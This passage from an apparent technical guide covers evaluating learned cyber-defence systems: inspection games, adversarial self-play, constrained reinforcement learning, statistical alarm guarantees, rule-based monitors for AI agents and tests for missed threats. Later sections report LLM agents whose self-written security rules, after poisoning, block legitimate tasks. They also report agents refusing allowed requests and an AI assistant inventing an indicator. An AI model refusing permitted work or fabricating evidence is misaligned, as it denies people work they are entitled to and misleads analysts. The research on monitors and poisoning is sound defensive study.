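When the attacker would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, von Stengel's solution is to review on the first night with a probability of one third, and otherwise on the second. Attacking on the first night then gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also gains 1/3 on average, because there is a one in three chance that the analysts have already used their review and the attack will succeed, and otherwise the attacker stays away and gains nothing. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to such a schedule, the other side obeys the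 rules for as long as any inspections remain.

For a learned security system, this would mean continuing to block or review a fixed share of some activity even when recent data contain no attacks. A reward calculated from those data favours stopping, so the commitment has to come from outside the reward.

### Training against an opponent that learns

Another approach is to train the defender against software that learns to attack it. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, developed this over several papers, beginning with a fixed attacker. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) treated intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem, which is a question of when to stop waiting and act. The attacker started at a random moment and then followed a set sequence of steps.

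In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) let the attacker make choices too, deciding when to begin an intrusion and when to break it off. Hammar and Stadler (2023) give the fullest account in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, which describes a network whose public gateway serves both customers and the attacker.

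Every 30 seconds, the defender either waits or takes the next of seven defensive actions in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway, which also shuts out the customers. The defender sees only the number of security alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees everything the defender sees and the defender's past actions. The defender's rewards are as follows, where n is the number of defensive actions it has left.

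| | Wait | Take the next action |
|---|---|---|
| **No intrusion** | 0 | −2/n |
| **Intrusion under way** | −1 | +20/n |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, and both get 0 in a step when the attacker breaks off an intrusion. Counting only the immediate reward, the defender breaks even on the first action when the probability of an intrusion is 0.07, and on the last when it is 0.09. The best thresholds also depend on what happens later, because the defender can take each action only once and the last one ends the game.

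Hammar and Stadler proved that, against any given attacker strategy, the defender has a best strategy based on thresholds. The defender takes its next action when its estimated probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold, which never falls as fewer actions remain. It may take a mild action on a weak suspicion, but the threshold for blocking the gateway is at least as high as that for any other action. The proof assumes that higher alert counts consistently point towards an intrusion, which was nearly always true in their measurements.

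This result makes learning much easier, because the defender has to find only seven thresholds and the attacker fourteen. The two sides learn by fictitious self-play. In each round, each side works out its best response to the other's current strategy, then adopts a random mixture of all the best responses it has found so far. If the process works, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

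Under its final strategy, the defender becomes more likely to act as its suspicion rises, with no sharp threshold, so the attacker can't be sure what level of suspicion will trigger a response.

### Results on an emulated network

Hammar and Stadler built a copy of a 31-device network, running real software such as web servers and databases. They measured alerts over 23,000 steps, or about eight days, and used the measurements to build a fast simulator for training. The learned strategies gave almost the same results on the copy as in the simulator.

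They compared the learned defender with two fixed rules. One acts whenever there is an alert. The other acts once Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, has dropped 100 packets. Both rules earned less reward as the attacker learned, while the learned defender improved.

Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against the Snort rule, a difference of about 30 seconds. The learned defender blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule. Intrusions lasted close to zero steps against the rule that responds to any alert, but only because that rule tended to use up all seven actions before an attack began. It blocked nearly all traffic, which nobody would accept on a working network.

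In the game, the attacker does best when the defender believes there is about a 25% chance of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler attribute this to the defender being uncertain enough to make mistakes, but not suspicious enough to use all its defences before the attack begins. When the defender is sure of an intrusion, the attacker's best choice is to end it.

These results show that a fixed rule can become less effective as an attacker adapts to it. They are weaker evidence that training against a learning opponent helps, because the comparison did not include a defender trained against a fixed attacker. Some or all of the advantage over Snort could come from learning the thresholds, regardless of the opponent used in training. Hammar and Stadler had already developed a defender trained against a fixed attacker for their earlier paper, so adding it to the comparison would be a natural next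 experiment.

### An opponent is only as good as its model

The attacker in this game learns when to attack but not how. During an intrusion, it picks commands at random from a list of 25, so it cannot learn that one kind of attack gets through more often than another. The game therefore doesn't cover the switch from A to B in the first example. Hammar and Stadler plan to give both sides a wider choice of actions, but their attacker would still be limited to moves that somebody had programmed.

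The defender's estimate of the probability of an intrusion has the same weakness. It depends on how many alerts those 25 commands raise and on the strategy the defender expects the attacker to follow. A real attack that raised fewer alerts would make the estimate too low, and the defender would wait when it should act. Testing on held-out attack types is therefore still necessary after this kind of training.

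Within those limits, the method has an advantage over tuning to past attacks. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender a minimum average reward against any opponent who uses only the moves in the game. The learned strategies are close to an equilibrium, so they should come close to that guarantee. The defender may be more cautious than necessary, because real attackers want money or information and aren't trying to minimise its reward.

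Giving the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed also carries over that reward's faults. Phan and colleagues' reward has a loophole in the final stage, so an attacker trained to minimise it would learn to avoid that stage, and the defender would get no practice at preventing data theft. A designer can avoid this by giving the attacker a separate reward based on what a real attacker would want, but the guarantee of a minimum reward then no longer applies.

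For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test their strategies on the real network they had copied. The close match between their simulator and the emulated network suggests that the alert measurements were good enough for training. But the attacker used the same 25 commands in both, so the match doesn't show how the defender would do against an attacker who used other methods.

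## Setting limits outside the reward

A designer who can't decide how heavily to penalise a missed threat may still know how many missed threats the organisation can tolerate. That number can be set as a limit, separate from the reward. Some limits apply during training, while others override the trained model's decisions or require someone to review activity it has allowed. All of them take up analysts' time or interrupt legitimate work, so a strict limit isn't necessarily a good one.

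### A ceiling on missed threats

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. In the standard form, which *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) sets out, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is within a budget. To limit missed threats, the designer can set the cost to 1 each time the system lets an attack through and 0 otherwise.

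The usual method turns the budget into an adjustable penalty called a multiplier, written λ.

1. Set λ to 0 and train on the original reward.
2. Measure the share of attacks that the system lets through.
3. If the share is above the ceiling, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower λ, but never below 0.
4. Subtract λ from the reward for every attack let through, train again and go back to step 2.

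In Canale's reward for sorting alerts, closing a harmless alert earns 1 more than reviewing it, and reviewing an attack earns 1.5 more than closing it. The multiplier adds λ to the second figure, so the break-even probability becomes

1 / (1 + 1.5 + λ) = 1 / (2.5 + λ)

This threshold is the original 0.4 when λ = 0 and falls to 0.1 when λ = 7.5. The "malicious" verdict still overtakes review at 0.5, so raising λ from 0 to 7.5 widens the range in which review is the best choice from 0.4–0.5 to 0.1–0.5.

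Here is an invented batch of 1,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks, in four groups that the system can tell apart.

| Group | Alerts | Attacks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| B | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| C | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| D | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Suppose the ceiling is 10% of attacks, and λ rises or falls by 0.05 for each percentage point above or below it.

| Round | λ | Break-even | Groups closed | Attacks closed |
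|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | A, B, C | 55% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.211 | A, B | 25% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.182 | A, B | 25% |
| 6 | 5.25 | 0.129 | A, B | 25% |
| 7 | 6.00 | 0.118 | A | 7% |

After round 7 the system is below the ceiling, so λ drifts down until closing group B earns more reward again, then jumps back up. The system settles into a cycle of closing group B in one round out of six, and the average miss rate is exactly 10%. A policy that closed one in six of the group B alerts at random would have the same result. The thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a general theorem that covers this case, which states that with a single constraint, a random mixture of two simple policies can be optimal. A cautious team could keep reviewing all of group B and accept a miss rate of 7%. Either way, analysts would see between 275 and 300 alerts instead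 of 50.

The multiplier acts as another reward weight, since λ = 6 has the same effect as changing the penalty for closing an attack from −1 to −7. The advantage is that the designer chooses a miss rate, which the organisation can understand, and the algorithm finds the weight. But anything in training that weakens the effect of a large penalty, such as rescaling rewards within small groups of answers, will also weaken the effect of the multiplier.

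The mathematics guarantees the ceiling only if training finds the best policy for each value of λ, which is not assured with neural networks. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* therefore reports how often its trained agents broke their limits and claims no formal guarantee. The paper also discounts costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a threat missed at step 100 counts only 37% as much toward the limit as one missed at the start, so a designer who wants to limit the actual number of misses should leave costs undiscounted.

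Some limits are impossible to meet together. If analysts can review only 200 of the 1,000 alerts, the best they can do is take groups D and C and a third of group B, which leaves 19 attacks closed without review. A training run with limits on both reviews and misses would keep raising its multipliers without ever satisfying them. Since no choice of weights can meet both limits, the organisation has to hire analysts, improve its detection or accept more misses.

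The more serious weakness is that the ceiling applies only to attacks like those in the training data. Suppose a new kind of attack makes up a fifth of all attacks and looks like group A. The system closes all of these and 10% of the rest, so it misses 28% of all attacks. The multiplier doesn't change, because the miss rate in the training data is still 10%.

### Taking options away from the learner

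A designer can also forbid certain actions outright. Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues, in *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks*, present their system, Jarvis-SDN, as one that constrains what a learner may explore. It controls a network in which central software tells the switches how to handle traffic. Every second it chooses what share of each user's packets to drop, in steps of 10%. Its reward is

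(1 − δ)F + δD

where F measures how well the network serves its users, D measures how harmless the traffic looks, and δ is a number between 0 and 1.

This is a weight, although it is described as a restriction. Every action remains available, and a small enough δ would make it worthwhile to let an attack through. Mudgerikar and colleagues leave to future work the use of security knowledge to guide exploration. A real restriction would, for example, prevent the controller from passing more than a tenth of the traffic from any user whose connection matches a known attack, whatever the reward. This would matter most for a system that learns on a live network, where every experiment has consequences.

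The difficulty is deciding when the restriction applies. Jarvis-SDN recognises attacks through "signatures" learned from recorded traffic. In tests on noisy traffic with attack types that were not in the training data, the signatures learned by reinforcement learning flagged 94% of hostile one-minute episodes, but also 42% of harmless ones. Signatures based on decision trees flagged every hostile episode and 99% of harmless ones. A ban that relied on either would slow down many innocent users.

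The signature agent also seemed to throttle ambiguous traffic until its classification was more certain, then either blocked it or let it through. Throttling would be a better middle option than monitoring because it limits the damage before the system decides. However, the published behaviour is an average over 1,000 episodes, so the apparent throttling may partly come from averaging connections that the agent blocked completely with others that it left alone.

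### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Some methods set an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee on the share of attacks it misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes several, including one by Tong and colleagues that takes the threshold from the ranked scores of held-out examples.

Suppose a team holds back 99 past attacks from training and has the trained system score how suspicious each one is. The team then lets the system close only alerts that score below the fifth-lowest of those attacks. If a new attack comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5 in 100 chance of scoring below the threshold. This holds for any model, however badly its reward was designed, but a bad model will send a large number of harmless alerts to review.

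That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 attacks the team might have collected. To be 95% confident that the threshold from its own set misses less than 5% of attacks, a team needs at least 59 attacks and must use the lowest score as the threshold. Many organisations don't have 59 well-documented attacks of the kind they worry about.

A buyer should check which error a guarantee covers. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) bounds how often a triage system automatically assigns an attack alert to the wrong technique, but not how often it misses attacks. Alerts left undecided don't count as errors, so a system that decides one attack alert in ten and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 5%.

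*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studies a guarantee for language models that classify network traffic. The model returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is an average over all traffic, so if 1% of the traffic is hostile, the system could be wrong about every attack and still meet the guarantee. A team that cares about missed threats has to calibrate on attacks alone.

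Such guarantees also fail if attackers change what the system measures. Li found that attackers who could query the model's scores reduced the coverage by up to 19 percentage points. Calibrating on altered traffic restores the guarantee if the defender knows how attackers will alter it, but that is a demanding requirement. Li's stronger remedy is to use only measurements that the attacker can't affect, even indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts then changed the model's input, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. That loss of accuracy may be worth accepting in a system that faces determined attackers.

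Even this guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of attack that differs from the calibration data in ways unrelated to tampering. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes the same problem in another field, where deployed systems encounter types of machine that were absent from calibration. The guarantee is useful for familiar attacks, but it would be a mistake to cite it for unfamiliar ones.

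### Rules that decide before the model

Fixed rules can decide some cases without a model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent against written rules just before the action runs. One rule blocks any message to an outside recipient if untrusted content influenced it and it contains sensitive information. FORGE blocks such a message even if an attacker has persuaded the agent to send it, because the agent cannot influence the check.

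The protection is only as good as the rules. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit. When no rule applies, the monitor uses a default, and if the default is to allow, anything the rule writer didn't think of goes through.

In alert triage, a rule can limit which alerts the model may close, as in Canale's complete detection system. Rare and severe warnings go directly to analysts. The system combines the remaining signals into alerts and gives each a risk score. Alerts that score 0.9 or more also bypass the model and go to analysts. The rest go to the model, which can close an alert only if it returns "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

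Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attack cases. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and only 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 in the model's place, the system still detected all 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model did close 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open.

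Losing none of 25 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system that lost one in ten such cases would still have about a 7% chance of losing none. In three new runs of the simulator, the model decided 23 cases and lost 4. Over all six runs, it lost 4 of the 48 cases it decided (about 8%), which is under 2% of all detected attacks.

Canale also tried other models in the same position, on the first three runs.

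| Model | Attacks lost (of 25) | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one supervised pass | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one supervised pass and GRPO | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two supervised passes | 0 | 10.2 |

The rules matter most for the worst model in the table. It lost 15 of the 25 cases it could affect, but only 12% of the 127 detected attacks. Even a model that closed everything it was allowed to could have lost at most 25, or 20%. In the earlier experiment, where language models judged every alert, they lost between 31% and 44%.

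The confidence rule did not restrain the small models, because their confidence was fixed at 0.9. Only the risk score stopped them from letting attacks through. For Gemini 4, the confidence rule stopped four attacks from getting through but added 2.5 false positives a day. A rule that depends on what the model reports about itself is a weak limit, and a designer should prefer one based on something the model doesn't produce.

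Better detection contributed more to the result than the rules did. In one simulated period, the same model kept 37% of all attacks when its alerts came from a simpler detection stage and 67% when they came from the improved one, with the same number of false positives. The improved stage links signals about a person, their devices and the services they use, so an attack tends to produce several alerts, and the model would have to close all of them to miss it.

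The rules can't help with an attack that raises no alert. The system detected 14 of 81 cases (17%) of the attack types that Canale held out when tuning the detection rules, compared with 113 of 128 (88%) of the types used for tuning. The model lost none of the 14, but the other 67 never reached it, so someone who looked only at the model's record would think the system was excellent.

### A deadline for monitored activity

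A deadline makes monitoring depend less on someone reading the record in time. If nobody has reviewed the activity after a fixed period, the system blocks it or puts it at the front of an analyst's queue.

In the invented example with three actions, monitoring an attack was worth 6s − 5, where s is the share of monitored attacks that someone stops in time. When s was one in six, monitoring was worth −4. Suppose half of all attacks do their damage more than a day after the first warning. Blocking any activity still unreviewed after a day stops all of these attacks. If analysts still catch one in six of the faster ones, s rises to 0.58 and monitoring is worth −1.5. If only 30% of attacks do their damage within an hour, a one-hour deadline raises s to 0.75 and the value to −0.5. The designer's original figure of −1 would be about right with a deadline between an hour and a day.

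In the Irish case, a one-day deadline would have required a decision on the first detection by 1 April, 43 days before the ransomware. A review would at least have meant that a person looked at the evidence while there was time to investigate.

A deadline also interrupts harmless activity that nobody has cleared. If a system monitors 1,000 cases a day and analysts can review 100, the system blocks the other 900 when the deadline passes, so monitoring only delays the block. The number of cases the system may monitor at once therefore needs a cap, based on how many the analysts can review. When the queue is full, the system has to either allow or block each new case.

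The deadline shouldn't be shorter than the time the system needs to tell an attack from noise. *OT-DETECT* (2026) analyses a detector for computer-controlled physical systems that keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold h. To guarantee that the chance of missing an attack is at most δ, the detector needs a window of at least

(θh + log(1/δ)) / c

measurements after the attack begins, rounded up. Here θ and c are positive constants, and c is smaller for attacks that are harder to distinguish from normal operation. With invented values of θ = 1, c = 0.5, h = 5 and δ = 0.05, the window is 16 measurements. Raising h to 10 to reduce false alarms lengthens it to 26. With h back at 5, an attack so subtle that c is 0.1 needs 80. If an attacker can do the damage in ten measurements, no deadline will help, and the system has to block on weaker evidence or accept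 the risk.

Intermediate warnings that don't stop an action have the same weakness as monitoring. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard that checks the actions of AI agents and rates them at one of five levels: pass, monitor, verify, modify or block. In the main evaluation, only "block" prevented an action. Before this training, the guard's base model with its best prompt rated 97% of forbidden actions "verify" or higher, yet at least one forbidden action went ahead in 20% of the attack episodes. After training, the guard also flagged 97%, but the share of successful attacks fell to 8%. The paper counts an attack as successful even if the guard blocks a later step, since the block doesn't undo what has already happened. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from blocking attacks at the right moment.

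### Reviewers who have been told it is safe

Sending allowed activity to a person is a safeguard only if that person reviews it with an open mind. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this at Microsoft with 167 professional analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without help, while another saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email.

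The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some. In each analyst's queue, one malicious email carried a false "non-malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who worked without the agent. False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. Analysts checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts more carefully than its "non-malicious" ones.

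This may have been a reasonable response to the trial's incentives rather than carelessness. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they too had a break-even probability of attack, 1/5, below which calling an email harmless scored better. Bono had also told them that the agent's "non-malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, so accepting one was the better bet unless something in the email gave cause for doubt. Bonuses for speed discouraged analysts from looking for such signs.

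Bono concludes that if analysts mostly agree with the agent when it judges emails safe, reviewing those emails adds little, so the agent should close them and leave analysts to concentrate on the rest. Microsoft's product already works this way. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, close to the rate Microsoft measured, this arrangement found about as many attacks as fully manual work and roughly three times as many per minute of analyst time.

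The trial's figures make it possible to compare the options. Suppose 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious. If an agent identifies 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, it marks 880 emails as harmless, including 24 attacks.

| What happens to the 880 emails | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 24 | 0 | none |
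| Analysts review them and see the verdict | 11 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without the verdict | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The paper labels its times as seconds, but nobody examines an email and its attachments in two seconds, so they must be minutes.)

Reviewers who can see the agent's verdict still catch 13 of the 24 attacks, but each one takes two hours to find. Bono's recommendation is reasonable for the whole pile, but it does not cover how the organisation would notice if the agent got worse. The study tested the agent on only 11 malicious emails, and an agent that missed one in five would still have a 9% chance of catching them all.

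In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of a working security centre, analysts and an AI assistant gave opposite verdicts on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had called the ticket malicious, and the analysts overruled it and closed the ticket as benign. They also caught an indicator that the assistant had made up. The seven disagreements fit Bono's finding that people scrutinise alarms, but they don't show whether people would question a mistaken all-clear. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater worry than the models' tendency to invent facts.

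### Random checks

Having people review a small random sample of what the system allowed, without knowing its verdict, takes much less work than reviewing everything. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before they see it. Reviewers should therefore get the evidence first, with the sampled items mixed into ordinary work so that they can't tell which ones the system allowed.

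In the email example, checking 50 of the 880 closed emails takes about two hours. The sample contains an average of 1.4 attacks if the agent misses 20% of attacks, and about 0.3 if it misses 5%. One sample is too few to tell these miss rates apart, but ten are enough. Because analysts without help missed 17% of attacks, the team should also divide the number of attacks it finds by 0.83 to estimate how many the samples contained.

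Random checks are poor at finding rare attacks. If 300 random checks of allowed cases find no attacks, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of allowed cases are attacks. But if the system allows 100,000 cases a day, almost 1,000 of them could still be attacks. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need to find no attacks in about 30,000 checks.

The team can get more from the same effort by checking risky cases more often, as long as every case has some chance of being checked. Suppose it checks one in ten of the cases just below the threshold for review and one in 500 of the cases that look harmless. Each attack it finds then represents about 10 attacks in the first group or about 500 in the second. Finding even one attack among the harmless-looking cases would be a good reason to investigate at once.

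### The cost of stopping too much

All of these limits lead to more blocking and more review, and both have drawbacks. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports a 2026 survey of 250 security and IT staff, in which the average investigation took 75 minutes. At that rate, an organisation with 500 alerts a day would need 78 analysts working eight-hour days to investigate them all. Two in five respondents had switched off a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up. The survey's sponsor sells an AI product that investigates alerts, so the figures may be too high, but it is believable that overloaded staff would switch rules off. If a limit produces more alerts than people can handle, they will remove it, and probably not very carefully.

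Automatic blocking saves analysts time but introduces its own errors. Canale compared a system that contained threats based on the model's classification with one in which a person reviewed every alert.

| | Automatic | Person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 6 | 76 |

The automatic system was three times as fast, but it contained about half as many attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. Canale would reserve automatic action for cases where the model is very confident and a mistake would cause little disruption. That seems right, though an easily reversed action, such as asking a user to log in again, needs much less confidence than shutting down a server.

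Some teams let an intruder continue on purpose. Blocking one stolen account alerts the attacker, while watching for a few hours may reveal the other accounts and machines they control, so that the team can remove them all together. This is a legitimate reason to monitor. In the earlier formula, s is close to 1 because people are following the attack and can cut it off. The same reason doesn't justify a learned policy that monitors thousands of cases nobody is following. Even when a team is watching, the monitoring needs a deadline and a boundary, such as keeping the intruder away from backups and customer data.

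Attackers can also exploit a strict defence. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied fast models that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough reviewer. When they padded harmless requests with meaningless extra parameters, one model, Cloudflare's Clef, escalated 97% of them. An attacker could send such requests to overload the reviewer. Blocking them automatically would also block some real customers, who send odd-looking requests too. A limit on how much harmless traffic the system may escalate protects the reviewer only while traffic resembles the traffic used to set the limit.

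Defences that write their own rules can start blocking too much after a single attack. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, examined a system that learns a new security rule from each attack it observes on an AI agent. After one successful attack involving group membership, the system wrote rules that also blocked legitimate requests. The agent had completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks in the test, but with the new rules it completed only 18 (36%). Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The agent still resisted the original attack every time, so a team that measured only security would have missed the problem.

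The fault can occur without an attacker. The system sometimes mistook harmless but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, for attacks, and these mistakes can also produce restrictive rules. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

Researchers tested two remedies. One gives the system a matching harmless example alongside each attack, to mark the boundary between the two. The other checks every new rule before saving it, by generating eight legitimate requests of the same kind and narrowing the rule if it would block them. A narrowed rule must still detect the original attack.

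| | Nemotron agent | gpt-oss-120b agent |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Check before saving | 88% | 60% |

The figures are shares of legitimate tasks completed, and the 52% and 36% come from separate sets of runs. Both remedies helped without weakening the defence against the attack, but neither was clearly better. One practical advantage of the check is that nobody has to supply the harmless examples by hand.

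Neither remedy brought the agents back to 100%. In some of the remaining failures, the rule was correct and explicitly allowed the request, but the agent refused because the request looked so much like the attack. Reading the rules would not have revealed this, so a team also has to test the agent on ordinary tasks after adding each rule and count how many it still completes.

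## Testing a trained system for missed threats

A reviewer can run five tests on a trained system before it goes live, starting with the one that takes the least work. Researchers often skip checks like these. McFadden and colleagues looked for 11 common errors in 66 papers and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8. They chose the milder judgement where the evidence was ambiguous, so the true average may be higher.

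### Score the simplest policies

The first test compares the trained policy with three policies that ignore their observations: one always allows, one always monitors and one always blocks. If any of them scores close to the trained policy, either the trained policy has learned little or the reward gives similar scores to good and useless defenders.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports results from CAGE 4, a public competition in which a team of agents defends a simulated company. Agents that did nothing scored −6,650 on average. One group of trained agents scored −6,300, only 5% better, while the paper's own design scored −2,048. Without the do-nothing score, nobody could tell that −6,300 was a failure. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) also uses a policy that never acts as a reference point.

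McFadden and colleagues recommend also testing a policy that picks actions at random. When they tried this with software that disguises malicious files, choosing at random achieved much of what the trained policy did. Half of the papers they reviewed had not fully shown that the learned policy caused the gains.

For alert triage, the reward table is enough to score the simple policies. The table below gives their scores under Canale's reward, leaving out the terms for citing evidence. The trained model is the GRPO version whose training included every attack type. Its score is a range because the published results don't separate "review" from "malicious" among the alerts it left open.

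| Policy | Average reward, 54% attacks (as tested) | Average reward, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Close everything | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| Review everything | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Call everything malicious | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| Trained model | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

On the test data, the trained model scores much higher than a policy of closing every alert. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, closing every alert would score higher, even though it would miss every attack and the trained model keeps 84% of attack alerts open. The reviewer should therefore compare the two at the attack rate expected in use. If closing every alert scores higher at that rate, the reward is not a useful measure of success, and the reviewer has to count missed threats directly.

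Beating the simple policies on reward is not enough either, because the reward may leave something out. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues removed a company's critical servers from a defender's reward. The trained agent earned the highest reward of the agents they compared, but protected those servers about as well as an agent that only monitored. It helps to repeat the comparison with a measure of actual harm, such as the ground-truth score that Bates and colleagues used in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

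Breaking the score into its parts also helps. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) did this in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* for the two defenders that most researchers use for comparison in CAGE 4. The two scores differed by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of those points came from a one-point penalty for each order to restore a machine. The simulator applies this penalty even when it discards the order because the agent is still busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check that stops one defender from sending orders that would be discarded, that defender lost another 146 points per episode, more than doubling its losses, even though it carried out exactly the same actions.

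### Compare actions on attacks and on harmless activity

The next test is to run the system on known attacks and on harmless activity, and count how often it chooses each action. The result is bad if the two sets of counts look alike. Before any training, Canale's small model closed 98.7% of the harmless alerts, but it also closed 84.4% of the attack alerts. It closed all 83 alerts from the four attack types that Canale later held out.

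"Monitor" needs its own row in this comparison. Suppose a system allows 50 of 1,000 attacks, monitors 800 and blocks 150. Its developer could truthfully report that it responded to 95% of the attacks. But if analysts stop one in six of the monitored attacks, about 717 of the 1,000 still succeed.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted their defenders' actions in this way for each type of attacker. But all nine of their experiments included an attacker, so the counts don't show what the defenders do when there isn't one. Counts like these should come from the record of what happened on the network, because an agent's own output includes orders that never took effect, as in CAGE 4.

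A single accuracy figure combines errors on attacks with errors on harmless activity. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 35 alerts with 97.1% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 88.6%. Both caught four of the five real attacks, so the difference came entirely from false alarms. A model that closed every alert would have missed all five attacks and still been 85.7% accurate. Five attacks are also far too few to estimate a miss rate, since one miss in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

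### Count lost attack cases as well as closed alerts

One attack can raise several alerts, so you can't work out how many attacks a model hides from analysts just by counting the attack alerts it closes. Canale counted both over a day and a half of simulated activity, which included 73 attacks. The detection stage caught 39 of them before any alerts reached a model.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Attack cases lost (of 39) |
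|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a safeguard | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with rare, severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 |

Flash-lite is a small commercial model, and Canale gave it no extra training. It removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it closed more than half of the attack alerts and lost 44% of the detected attacks. Only 22 of the original 73 attacks reached an analyst.

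The safeguard used the same two limits, on confidence and risk score, as Canale's complete system. It kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model had closed (45%), but recovered only 6 of the 17 lost cases (35%), so counting alerts overstates how much of the problem it fixed.

The two counts can rank systems differently. Letting severe signals bypass Gemini 4 led to one more closed attack alert but three fewer lost cases. If the rankings differ, lost cases matter more, because an analyst needs only one open alert to start investigating.

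Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how much work it saves. Flash-lite removed about 45 false alarms over the period but lost 17 attacks, a terrible ratio of one attack for every two or three false alarms. The ratio would be better in a real company, because Canale's simulated one suffers an unrealistic 49 attacks a day. Even so, few organisations would accept losing 44% of the attacks they had already detected.

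*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports a second set of measurements, from 1,247 alerts that language models investigated by searching the logs. Five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. A redesigned system, in which one agent challenges each proposed decision and another judges the dispute, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

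That is a large improvement, but all the attack alerts came from one four-day attack scenario, so the test is weak evidence of how many separate attacks each system would miss. The alerts were also spread very unevenly across the stages of the attack. Of the 225 alerts, 220 came from someone scanning a web server for weaknesses, and only two came from the attacker gaining higher privileges. A system could miss both of those and the three remaining alerts and still have a miss rate of 2.2%. The reviewer should therefore list misses by stage of attack.

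Reading some of the wrongly closed alerts can reveal why the system closed them. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned nothing, even though an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

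### Test new kinds of attack, and train more than once

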